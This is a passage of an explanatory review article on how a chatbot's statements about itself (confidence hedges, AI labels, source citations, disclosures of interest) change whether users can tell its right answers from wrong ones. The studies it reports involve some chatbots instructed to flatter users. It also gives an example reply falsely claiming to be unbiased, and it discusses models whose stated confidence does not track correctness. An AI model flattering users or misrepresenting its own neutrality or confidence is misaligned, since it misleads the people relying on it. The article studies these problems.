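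The good result for the logic questions may be partly luck. It was the only significant improvement among 12 comparisons of the same measure, and its *p* value of .04 was just under the usual .05 threshold. No group's final accuracy differed significantly from that of the group given plain advice. The study also tested the disclaimer under favourable conditions. The disclaimer was new to participants, it appeared at the end of the advice rather than at the edge of a screen, and participants had already worked on the question themselves. People who have seen the same disclaimer many times, and have not tried to answer the question themselves, will probably react less to it.

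### AI labels on true and false posts

Companies and governments also use AI labels partly as warnings. They hope that readers who know a machine wrote a text will examine it more closely and so believe fewer falsehoods. On average, AI labels slightly lower the credibility of news, but that average comes from accurate articles, so it doesn't show whether labels make people less likely to believe false ones.

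Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, found that labels made people less discerning, lowering belief in true posts and raising belief in false ones. They showed 433 Chinese adults eight social media posts about food safety and disease prevention, all written by GPT-4. Half were accurate and half repeated rumours that an official fact-checking site had debunked. They randomly varied whether a post had a red notice at the top stating that it had been detected as AI-generated. Participants rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5.

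The coefficient of −0.922 that Lin and Zhang cite for false posts is an interaction, which compares the label's effect on false posts with its effect on correct ones. Their statistical model uses correct posts with a label as its baseline. A number like that could arise even if the label badly damaged correct posts and left false ones alone. To find the effect on false posts, we have to add up the coefficients for each kind of post.

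| | No label | AI label | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct posts | 0.209 | 0 (baseline) | −0.209 |
| False posts | 0.209 + 0.087 − 0.922 = −0.626 | 0.087 | +0.713 |
| Correct minus false | 0.835 | −0.087 | −0.922 |

In this study, participants rated correct posts 0.835 points more credible than false ones when neither had labels. Adding labels eliminated that difference. The labels raised the credibility of false posts by 0.713 points, more than three times as much as they lowered the credibility of correct ones.

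The size of the effect depended heavily on the topic. For people with average attitudes to AI, the label raised the credibility of false posts about food safety by 1.05 points. Lin and Zhang don't report the figure for posts about disease, but if the effects for the two topics average 0.713, the effect for disease was only about 0.37. Each topic had just two false posts, so one or two unusual posts could have produced much of the result. Lin and Zhang found no significant differences in credibility between individual posts, but that doesn't show that the label affected each post equally.

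Disliking AI did little to protect people from being misled by labels. On food safety, people with strongly negative attitudes rated false posts 0.69 points more credible when they carried a label, and correct posts 0.44 points less credible. People with mild attitudes rated labeled false posts 1.42 points higher and labeled correct posts 0.19 points lower. Discernment, the gap between ratings of correct and false posts, fell by 1.13 points in the first group and 1.61 in the second.

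Lin and Zhang had predicted the opposite of both results. They suggest that the label made false claims seem objective, through the machine heuristic, and made correct explanations seem cold. Each account is plausible, but it isn't clear why readers who didn't know which posts were false would apply one idea to the false posts and the other to the true ones. Lin and Zhang also point to favourable attitudes to AI in China, which could explain a general rise in credibility but not the fall for correct posts.

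In some other experiments, people rated headlines as less accurate when they carried an AI label, whether the headlines were true or false, according to the review of earlier work in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. The Chinese result needs repeating with many more posts before anyone concludes that labels make falsehoods more believable. The evidence that labels lower belief in true content is firmer, but neither pattern means that people became better at telling true from false.

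### Warnings about misinformation

Warnings about false news caused similar problems before chatbots were common. Katherine Clayton and colleagues reported in 2020 that a general warning about misleading articles on social media lowered Americans' belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Tags marking particular headlines as disputed or false did not lower belief in untagged true headlines. A general warning is not tied to one claim as a tag is, so it applies to everything that follows.

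Tags help only if they are on the right claims. PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines study finds* describes a 2,159-person experiment, led by Matthew DeVerna of Indiana University, in which ChatGPT's fact-checks could lower people's trust in accurate headlines. ChatGPT judged individual headlines rather than giving general warnings, so being specific is not enough to make a warning helpful.

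People may also apply a warning according to their politics rather than a story's accuracy. Kreps and colleagues tested a notice that an article might contain misleading, AI-generated content. The notice made Democrats doubt a story that favoured their own side but not one that didn't, and it had the opposite effect on Republicans.

Discrediting AI beforehand had not significantly weakened the influence of the article on trickle-down economics. The researchers suggested that readers had become wary but didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. In a second experiment, they therefore told some readers afterwards that fact-checkers had found the article misleading, and summarised the main criticisms of the theory. This correction reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations. The advance warning reduced it by 0.25, which was not significant, although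 the two effects did not differ significantly. Only readers who received both showed no detectable influence from the article.

A chatbot's maker can't easily copy this, because it would have to know an answer was false to attach a correction, and it could then simply change the answer. The experiment also used only a misleading article, so it can't show whether the warning would have made readers equally suspicious of an accurate one.

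### Naming a particular fault

A warning can describe the kind of error more precisely without identifying individual errors. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings about flattery in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict, and instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Throughout the conversation, one group saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI. A second group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with users who were wrong, and a third group's also said that such agreement can harm relationships. A control group saw no banner.

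Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Both fuller warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people remained about as sure that they had been in the right, and about as unwilling to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a flattering AI without changing its influence on them.

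The fuller warnings had similar effects on perceived objectivity and on people's belief that they were in the right, though only the first effect was statistically significant. They lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and the belief by 0.08 and 0.09. Before the experiment, the researchers had decided to treat a warning as having no meaningful effect on behaviour if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15. They tested both fuller warnings on self-righteousness and willingness to make amends, and only one of the four comparisons met that standard. The safest conclusion is that any benefit was small.

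Warnings about an attempt to persuade have worked better. Orchinik and Rand's warning about hidden motives cut a chatbot's political influence by nearly half. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a July 2026 test of 1,500 people in the UK, in which disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent also reduced its influence. One explanation is that people usually have an opposing view to defend when a chatbot tries to persuade them, whereas resisting flattery means arguing against their own view. A warning about persuasion gives them a reason to resist, which they already wanted to do.

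All of these chatbots flattered their users, as the warning described. Nobody gave the warning to people whose chatbot was candid, or measured what happened when a chatbot honestly told someone that they had been in the right. Users who have learned to discount agreement may discount it even when it is honest.

### From suspicion to checking

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people deal with a chatbot's errors. It distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, checking it, and relying on it. Warnings mostly aim to make people sceptical, while researchers mostly measure reliance, so when a warning fails, the problem could be at any step. People might not have noticed the warning, might have become doubtful but not checked the answer, or might have checked and missed the error. Blanchard and colleagues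 found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the approaches they reviewed, and that information about where an AI tends to fail was more promising.

People can check a chatbot without distrusting it, just as accountants reconcile the books without suspecting a colleague of theft. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that checking can be a routine, and that it takes less effort in a chat than in many of the settings where psychologists first studied automated advice. A user can look up a fact, ask for a new answer or ask the chatbot to explain itself. The last two are weaker checks, because the same model can repeat its mistake in a new answer or justify it in an explanation. Someone who always opens the source before acting on a medical answer will catch some errors without rejecting correct answers out of suspicion.

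Even trained experts can miss AI errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70 per cent did. Those whose version contained deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given an error-free version. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but 20 hours of instruction, far more than any on-screen notice could provide, did not make them immune to plausible mistakes in their own field.

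## What could a model say about itself so that trust follows reliability?

A chatbot's statement about itself can raise discernment by indicating which answers are likely to be wrong, or by prompting people to check answers they would otherwise have accepted. Suppose a chatbot gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones to a user who can't tell them apart. The user accepts 90 per cent of unhedged answers and 50 per cent of hedged ones. If the chatbot hedges 12 answers at random, the user accepts about 85 per cent of both right and wrong answers, and discernment is zero. If it instead hedges six right answers and six wrong ones, the user accepts 87 per cent of the right answers and 66 per cent of the wrong ones. Discernment is then 21 points, although the user knows no more about the subject than before.

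A useful self-description therefore has to vary with how reliable the answer is, or send people to a source that does. A model could describe its confidence, sources and maker's interests this way, but the evidence that this works is uneven.

### How sure the model is of this answer

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), the best-known test of hedging, Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw replies based on Microsoft Copilot's answers from July 2023, half of which were wrong. In one group, half the replies began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". Participants could open the links in the replies or search the web.

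| Replies | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discernment (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 88.7% | 59.9% | 28.8 |
| First-person hedges on half | 90.2% | 52.2% | 38.0 |

First-person hedges lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 15 points without lowering acceptance of right ones. The researchers had placed the hedges without regard to whether an answer was right, so participants can't have used them to work out which answers to doubt. The hedges must have worked by making people check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web for 34 per cent of the hedged answers and 23 per cent of the others.

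Most of the gain also appeared on answers that had no hedge. In the first-person group, discernment was about 41 points on hedged answers and 36 on unhedged ones, compared with 21.5 among people who saw no hedges. A few admissions of doubt seem to have made people more careful throughout. That is encouraging, but the effect may fade after more than eight questions, and this breakdown comes from an exploratory analysis.

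A model's choice of words also affects how much people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4 per cent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84 per cent when it began "I'm pretty confident it's". The figures are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but the 32-point gap between "sure" and "confident" is unlikely to be due to chance. A model that switches between these phrases for variety would change how much people rely on it for no good reason.

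Hedges would be more useful if they appeared mainly on wrong answers, but that requires some sign of when the model is likely to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared one such sign, the probabilities that models calculate internally, with people's judgement. Participants read answers from three older models and estimated the chance that each was right. Across pairs of one right and one wrong answer, their estimates were higher for the right one about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time.

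Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" in their explanations. When the researchers kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own final answers to the questions did not improve. They knew too little about the subjects to do better than the model, so knowing that an answer was doubtful was of limited use to them. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right only 33 per cent of the time.

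A model's internal probability for an answer also differs from the confidence it states when asked. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer a question, state their confidence, and later decide whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. Stated confidence predicted that decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Once Kumaran removed what stated confidence shared with the internal probabilities, the remainder predicted correctness barely better than chance. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it was their own than when a user proposed it. For some wrong answers, confidence rose from close to zero when the user proposed them to as much as 60 per cent when they were the model's own. Developers would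 therefore do better to base hedges on internal probabilities, checked against real results, than on the model's stated confidence.

### What people make of a confidence label

Companies could also display a model's confidence beside its answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some screenshots included a label, a percentage or a sentence expressing high or low confidence. The researchers assigned the confidence level without regard to whether the answer was right.

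Participants rated answers labelled high-confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those labelled low-confidence 3.62. They also rated right answers 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The arbitrary labels therefore affected ratings as much as correctness did, though both effects were small. The labels did not change the gap between right and wrong answers, as expected, since they carried no information. The experiment therefore can't show how much accurate labels would help.

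Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, who disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took "85 per cent" to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought that a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." A number that a developer intends to help users decide what to check could lead this user not to check at all.

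*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of showing a model's uncertainty. In the study, 192 people saw medical questions with answers from an OpenAI model, half of which were wrong. The model's uncertainty was shown as a single score, as a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or as shading on individual words. Discernment was about 31 points without any of these, 31 with the shading, 30 with the diagram and 22 with the single score, but the differences were not statistically significant. The diagram cut the share of questions on which people opened a link from 56 to 32 per cent. The paper suggests that people used the diagram to judge the answer instead of looking elsewhere, but its scores came from the same model that had made the errors.

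### Whether it looked the answer up

A model could say whether it searched for an answer or produced it from its weights. This would correct the belief that chatbots pass on stored facts. It is also one of the few statements about a chatbot that don't depend on the model's insight into itself, because the software records each search and the company can generate the statement from that record.

The statement helps more when searching improves the answer more. Searching should matter a good deal for last week's news, but leading systems now lose little without it on established knowledge. In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), AI agents tried 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, once with web search and once without. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with search and 46 without, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both times. GLM 5.3, a weaker model,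 solved 21 with search and 26 without. Each agent had only one attempt under each condition, and differences of this size could be chance.

Searching introduced some errors. Opus took starting values from a published paper when the problem had specified different ones, a mistake it did not make without the web. Two weaker agents found the right paper for another problem but used its formulas for five dimensions when the question was about four. A reader who took "I looked this up" to mean that the answer had been verified would have accepted all of these errors.

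One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said that a link makes it seem as if the chatbot "actually went in and did research". A better statement would give what the search found and where, such as a figure on a named page with its date. If the chatbot hasn't searched, it could mention that when the facts may have changed and leave it out when they can't have.

### Interests and slants

If someone asks which AI subscription to buy, a chatbot could begin by naming the company that made it and saying that this company sells one of the options. This disclosure would be useless on questions where the company has no stake.

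The evidence for such disclosures is indirect. Orchinik and Rand's warning about hidden motives worked better than DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice about bias, but neither experiment could show whether a warning weakens false arguments more than true ones.

A disclosure could still raise discernment if it appeared only on questions the chatbot answers less reliably. If its answers about its maker's products are less reliable than its other answers, a disclosure on those alone would work like the well-placed hedges in the opening example. But if they are just as reliable, the disclosure would make people reject correct answers needlessly. The company, or preferably an outside auditor, would have to measure whether reliability differs.

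Slants are harder to describe, because a model can't be relied on to detect its own, and people who hear that a chatbot favours the other party tend to resist everything it says. It may be better for the model to say what its answer leaves out. According to GeekWire, the slanted chatbots in the experiments by Fisher and colleagues had more effect when they framed an issue around values such as security or fairness than when they used persuasive techniques such as appeals to fear. A chatbot that has argued for more police could add that critics would ask what the same money might do for schools. This gives readers another consideration to weigh without suggesting that an opponent wrote the answer, but the approach needs testing.

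### Reasons and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models (2025)*, a later experiment led by Sunnie Kim, separated the effects of explanations and links. Each of 308 Americans answered eight obscure factual questions with help from a fictitious AI that was right half the time. Its replies included an explanation, three links, both or neither.

| Reply included | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discernment (percentage points) |
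|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

Discernment starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Links raised discernment by 16 points, even though people who had only links opened one on just 28 per cent of the questions.

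The links led to real, mostly accurate pages, so a wrong answer often came with a link to evidence against it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, notes that citations can also increase trust when they only weakly support the answer. Citing sources therefore helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the sources would expose an error and enough people open them. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted quoted passages tied to particular claims, which would make checking quicker.

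The best choice also depends on how often the AI is right, because explanations that merely make people more trusting help when the model is good but do harm when it is poor. If the AI were right nine times out of ten and people behaved as they did in the table, they would answer 69 per cent of questions correctly with links alone, 72 per cent with explanations alone and 74 per cent with both.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested what makes explanations useful for catching errors. Its score is the average of readers' accuracy in judging four groups of answers: right and wrong answers, each split into those that were easy or hard to judge without the explanation. Random guessing would score 0.5. The readers were mostly language models, because the matching human study had only 19 students. Those students judged maths answers correctly 84 per cent of the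 time without explanations and 81 per cent with them.

More accurate models tended to get lower scores, mainly because they did worse on their wrong answers. Training on people's preferences had the same effect in one small model. Before the training, readers caught 72 per cent of the wrong maths answers that had looked right without an explanation. Afterwards, they caught 60 per cent. Rewriting explanations in simpler or more orderly language didn't reliably help. Hedging the least confident answers worked no better than hedging all of them, which conflicts with the more hopeful result of Steyvers and colleagues. But their readers were people and these were language models, and a hedge is less useful to a model that can partly work out the answer than to a person who can't.

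New information did help. For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues had a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. For maths, comparing several answers to the same problem and pointing out where they disagreed produced a similar gain. A chatbot could make this comparison without outside help, by trying the problem again and telling the user if it got different results.

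### Short lessons

A chatbot might also explain how it works when someone first uses it. In *Generative AI Literacy*, Zhang and Magerko (2025) reviewed 100 sources and drew up 12 guidelines for teaching people about generative AI, which include explaining that it can state falsehoods and that its empathy is fake. They did not test whether people who learn these things rely on AI more sensibly.

GeekWire reports that people who already knew something about AI were swayed less by the slanted chatbots in Fisher's experiments, and Fisher recommends more education. But people who know about AI differ from others in many ways, and being swayed less is an improvement only if the chatbot is wrong. Chen and colleagues' short video about how language models work made people warier of contradictory replies, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

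Knowing that a model predicts words does little to help people decide whether to believe a particular sentence. A UNESCO flow chart that Zhang and Magerko cite is more practical. It advises against using ChatGPT when accuracy is critical and the user can't verify the answer. That rule directs people's effort to the questions where errors matter, but anyone who followed it strictly would miss good advice from a reliable model.

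### One question, three replies

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether rent control makes housing more affordable, and the chatbot replies that rent control tends to reduce the supply of homes. The user then asks, "You're a machine, so you're unbiased, right?"

A model might agree and reply, "Yes. I'm an AI, so I have no opinions or biases." Most people would probably believe it, as most participants did when Pataranutaporn and colleagues told them a chatbot had no motives. But a chatbot instructed to argue against rent control could give the same reply just as convincingly, so any trust the reply created would be unwarranted.

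A blanket warning might read, "I'm an AI and may be biased or make mistakes. Please verify important information." This is true, but it leaves readers to work out what to verify and how. Tests of similar notices have mostly found little effect.

A third reply could accept what is true in the user's theory and correct the rest: "I gain nothing from what you decide about rent control. But I learned from what people have written, and a company shaped how I answer, so I can still lean one way or be wrong. I didn't look anything up for this answer. I'm fairly sure strict limits discourage some new building, but I'm not sure how much. You could check my answer against a recent review of the research and see whether it separates the effects on current tenants from those on people still looking for a home."

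| Part of the reply | Evidence for including it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It gains nothing | Having no stake removes one common cause of false testimony | People may take this as proof of neutrality and stop reading |
| It can lean or be wrong | Fisher and colleagues found that even an uninstructed chatbot moved people to the left on some topics | A general admission of bias had almost no effect on its own |
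| It didn't look anything up | Many people think chatbots retrieve stored answers | Chandra and colleagues found that leading agents did nearly as well without searching, so people may doubt the answer too much |
| It is unsure how much | First-person hedges raised discernment in *I’m Not Sure, But…* | The model's stated doubt may not follow its real errors, as Kumaran found |
| How to check | Links raised discernment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Most people didn't open them |

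Nobody has tested this illustrative reply. Each sentence is based on a different experiment with different wording, and the sentences may not work together. The reply is also the longest of the three, and Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A fair test would randomly assign people to one of the three replies, follow it with accurate answers for some and slanted answers for others, and record what they accepted and what they checked.

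### Candour, cheap talk and commercial interest

One objection is that admitting faults makes a chatbot seem honest, so people trust it more than they should. An interviewee in the study by Warren and colleagues took a low-confidence label to be the company saying "we want to let you at least know we're trying". Tolsdorf and colleagues found that people trusted a chatbot more after probing it for faults, and they think one reason is that users treat its replies as deliberate and reasoned. An admission of doubt could easily strengthen that impression.

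The hedging experiment is somewhat reassuring because first-person hedges led people to accept fewer wrong answers but barely changed how trustworthy they thought the system was (3.86 on a five-point scale, against 3.90 without hedges). A rise in trust would do no harm if people also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so researchers should measure both.

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker could make it just as easily whether or not it was true. Much of what a chatbot says about itself is cheap talk, such as "I'm being objective," or "I'm not sure" if the model says it regardless of the facts. But outsiders can check a model's hedges against its errors over thousands of questions, and its claims to have searched against the software's records. Advice on how to check an answer needs less trust, because the user can follow it and see the result.

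Advice to check a chatbot's answer should direct people to a different source. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants with high trust tended to check the chatbot's answers by asking the same chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, people also agreed more often with a warm version of it than with a less warm one. A friendly offer to double-check could therefore keep people from consulting a better source.

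If a model hedged every answer, its hedges would soon carry no information, and people would probably stop reading them. The experiments described here can't show how quickly this happens, since none of them followed people through weeks of ordinary use. Most of the benefit in the hedging experiment came from people taking more care with all answers, and that effect is the most likely to wear off. People would have a reason to keep noticing hedges that appeared rarely and mostly on wrong answers.

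Companies also have a commercial reason to hide a model's uncertainty. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again (2.91 out of 5) than people who saw no hedges (3.25). Impersonal hedges didn't reduce willingness to return (3.36), but they did less to stop people accepting errors. A company that chose its wording to bring customers back would therefore choose impersonal hedges, even though they are less useful. Confident errors can also hurt a company by reducing trust. When Warren and colleagues revealed whether an answer had been right, trust fell further on average among people who had seen a high-confidence signal. This hurts the company only when users find out about the error, which they often don't.

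### When modesty misleads

A model that understates its reliability also causes errors. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 49 of 50 problems that would take a world expert about a day or less. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers as wrong, but the physicists who had set those problems looked again and found that the AI was right and their own solutions contained subtle mistakes. Someone who believed a general warning about AI errors might have kept the human solutions. Astra itself also erred toward understatement when, without web search, it wrongly declared two problems impossible to solve.

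By the earlier calculation, if an AI is right in 98 per cent of disagreements and all mistakes count equally, a warning that lowers acceptance of right answers by more than about two percentage points does more harm than good, even if people then reject every wrong answer. GLM 5.3 solved only 42 per cent of the same problems with search. At that rate, a warning would be worthwhile even if it put people off right answers slightly more than wrong ones.

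The hedging experiment suggests roughly when a model should express doubt. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered acceptance of right answers by about 4 points and of wrong answers by about 8. At those rates, a hedge does more good than harm only if the answer has less than about a 70 per cent chance of being right. The threshold should be higher for a drug dose than for a quiz question, but it is far below a leading model's accuracy on a well-defined calculation.

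Warnings written for the chatbots of 2023, particularly that they can't do mathematics, can therefore mislead people about those of late 2026. But it would also be a mistake to generalize the physics result to everything else. The agents could write and run programs, most of them worked at their highest reasoning setting, and every problem had a definite answer. A quick reply about a tenancy dispute has none of these advantages, so a score of 49 out of 50 is little evidence that the reply is reliable. Chandra and colleagues add that agents are still poor at choosing which problems are worth solving.

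A company could instead have its chatbot cite current test results for the kind of question asked, and say when there are none. For a calculation like those in the physics test, the chatbot could say that the model got 49 of 50 similar problems right and suggest checking that the question states every assumption. For the tenancy dispute, it could say that it has no comparable results and link to the relevant law. The company would have to update these statements with every new model.
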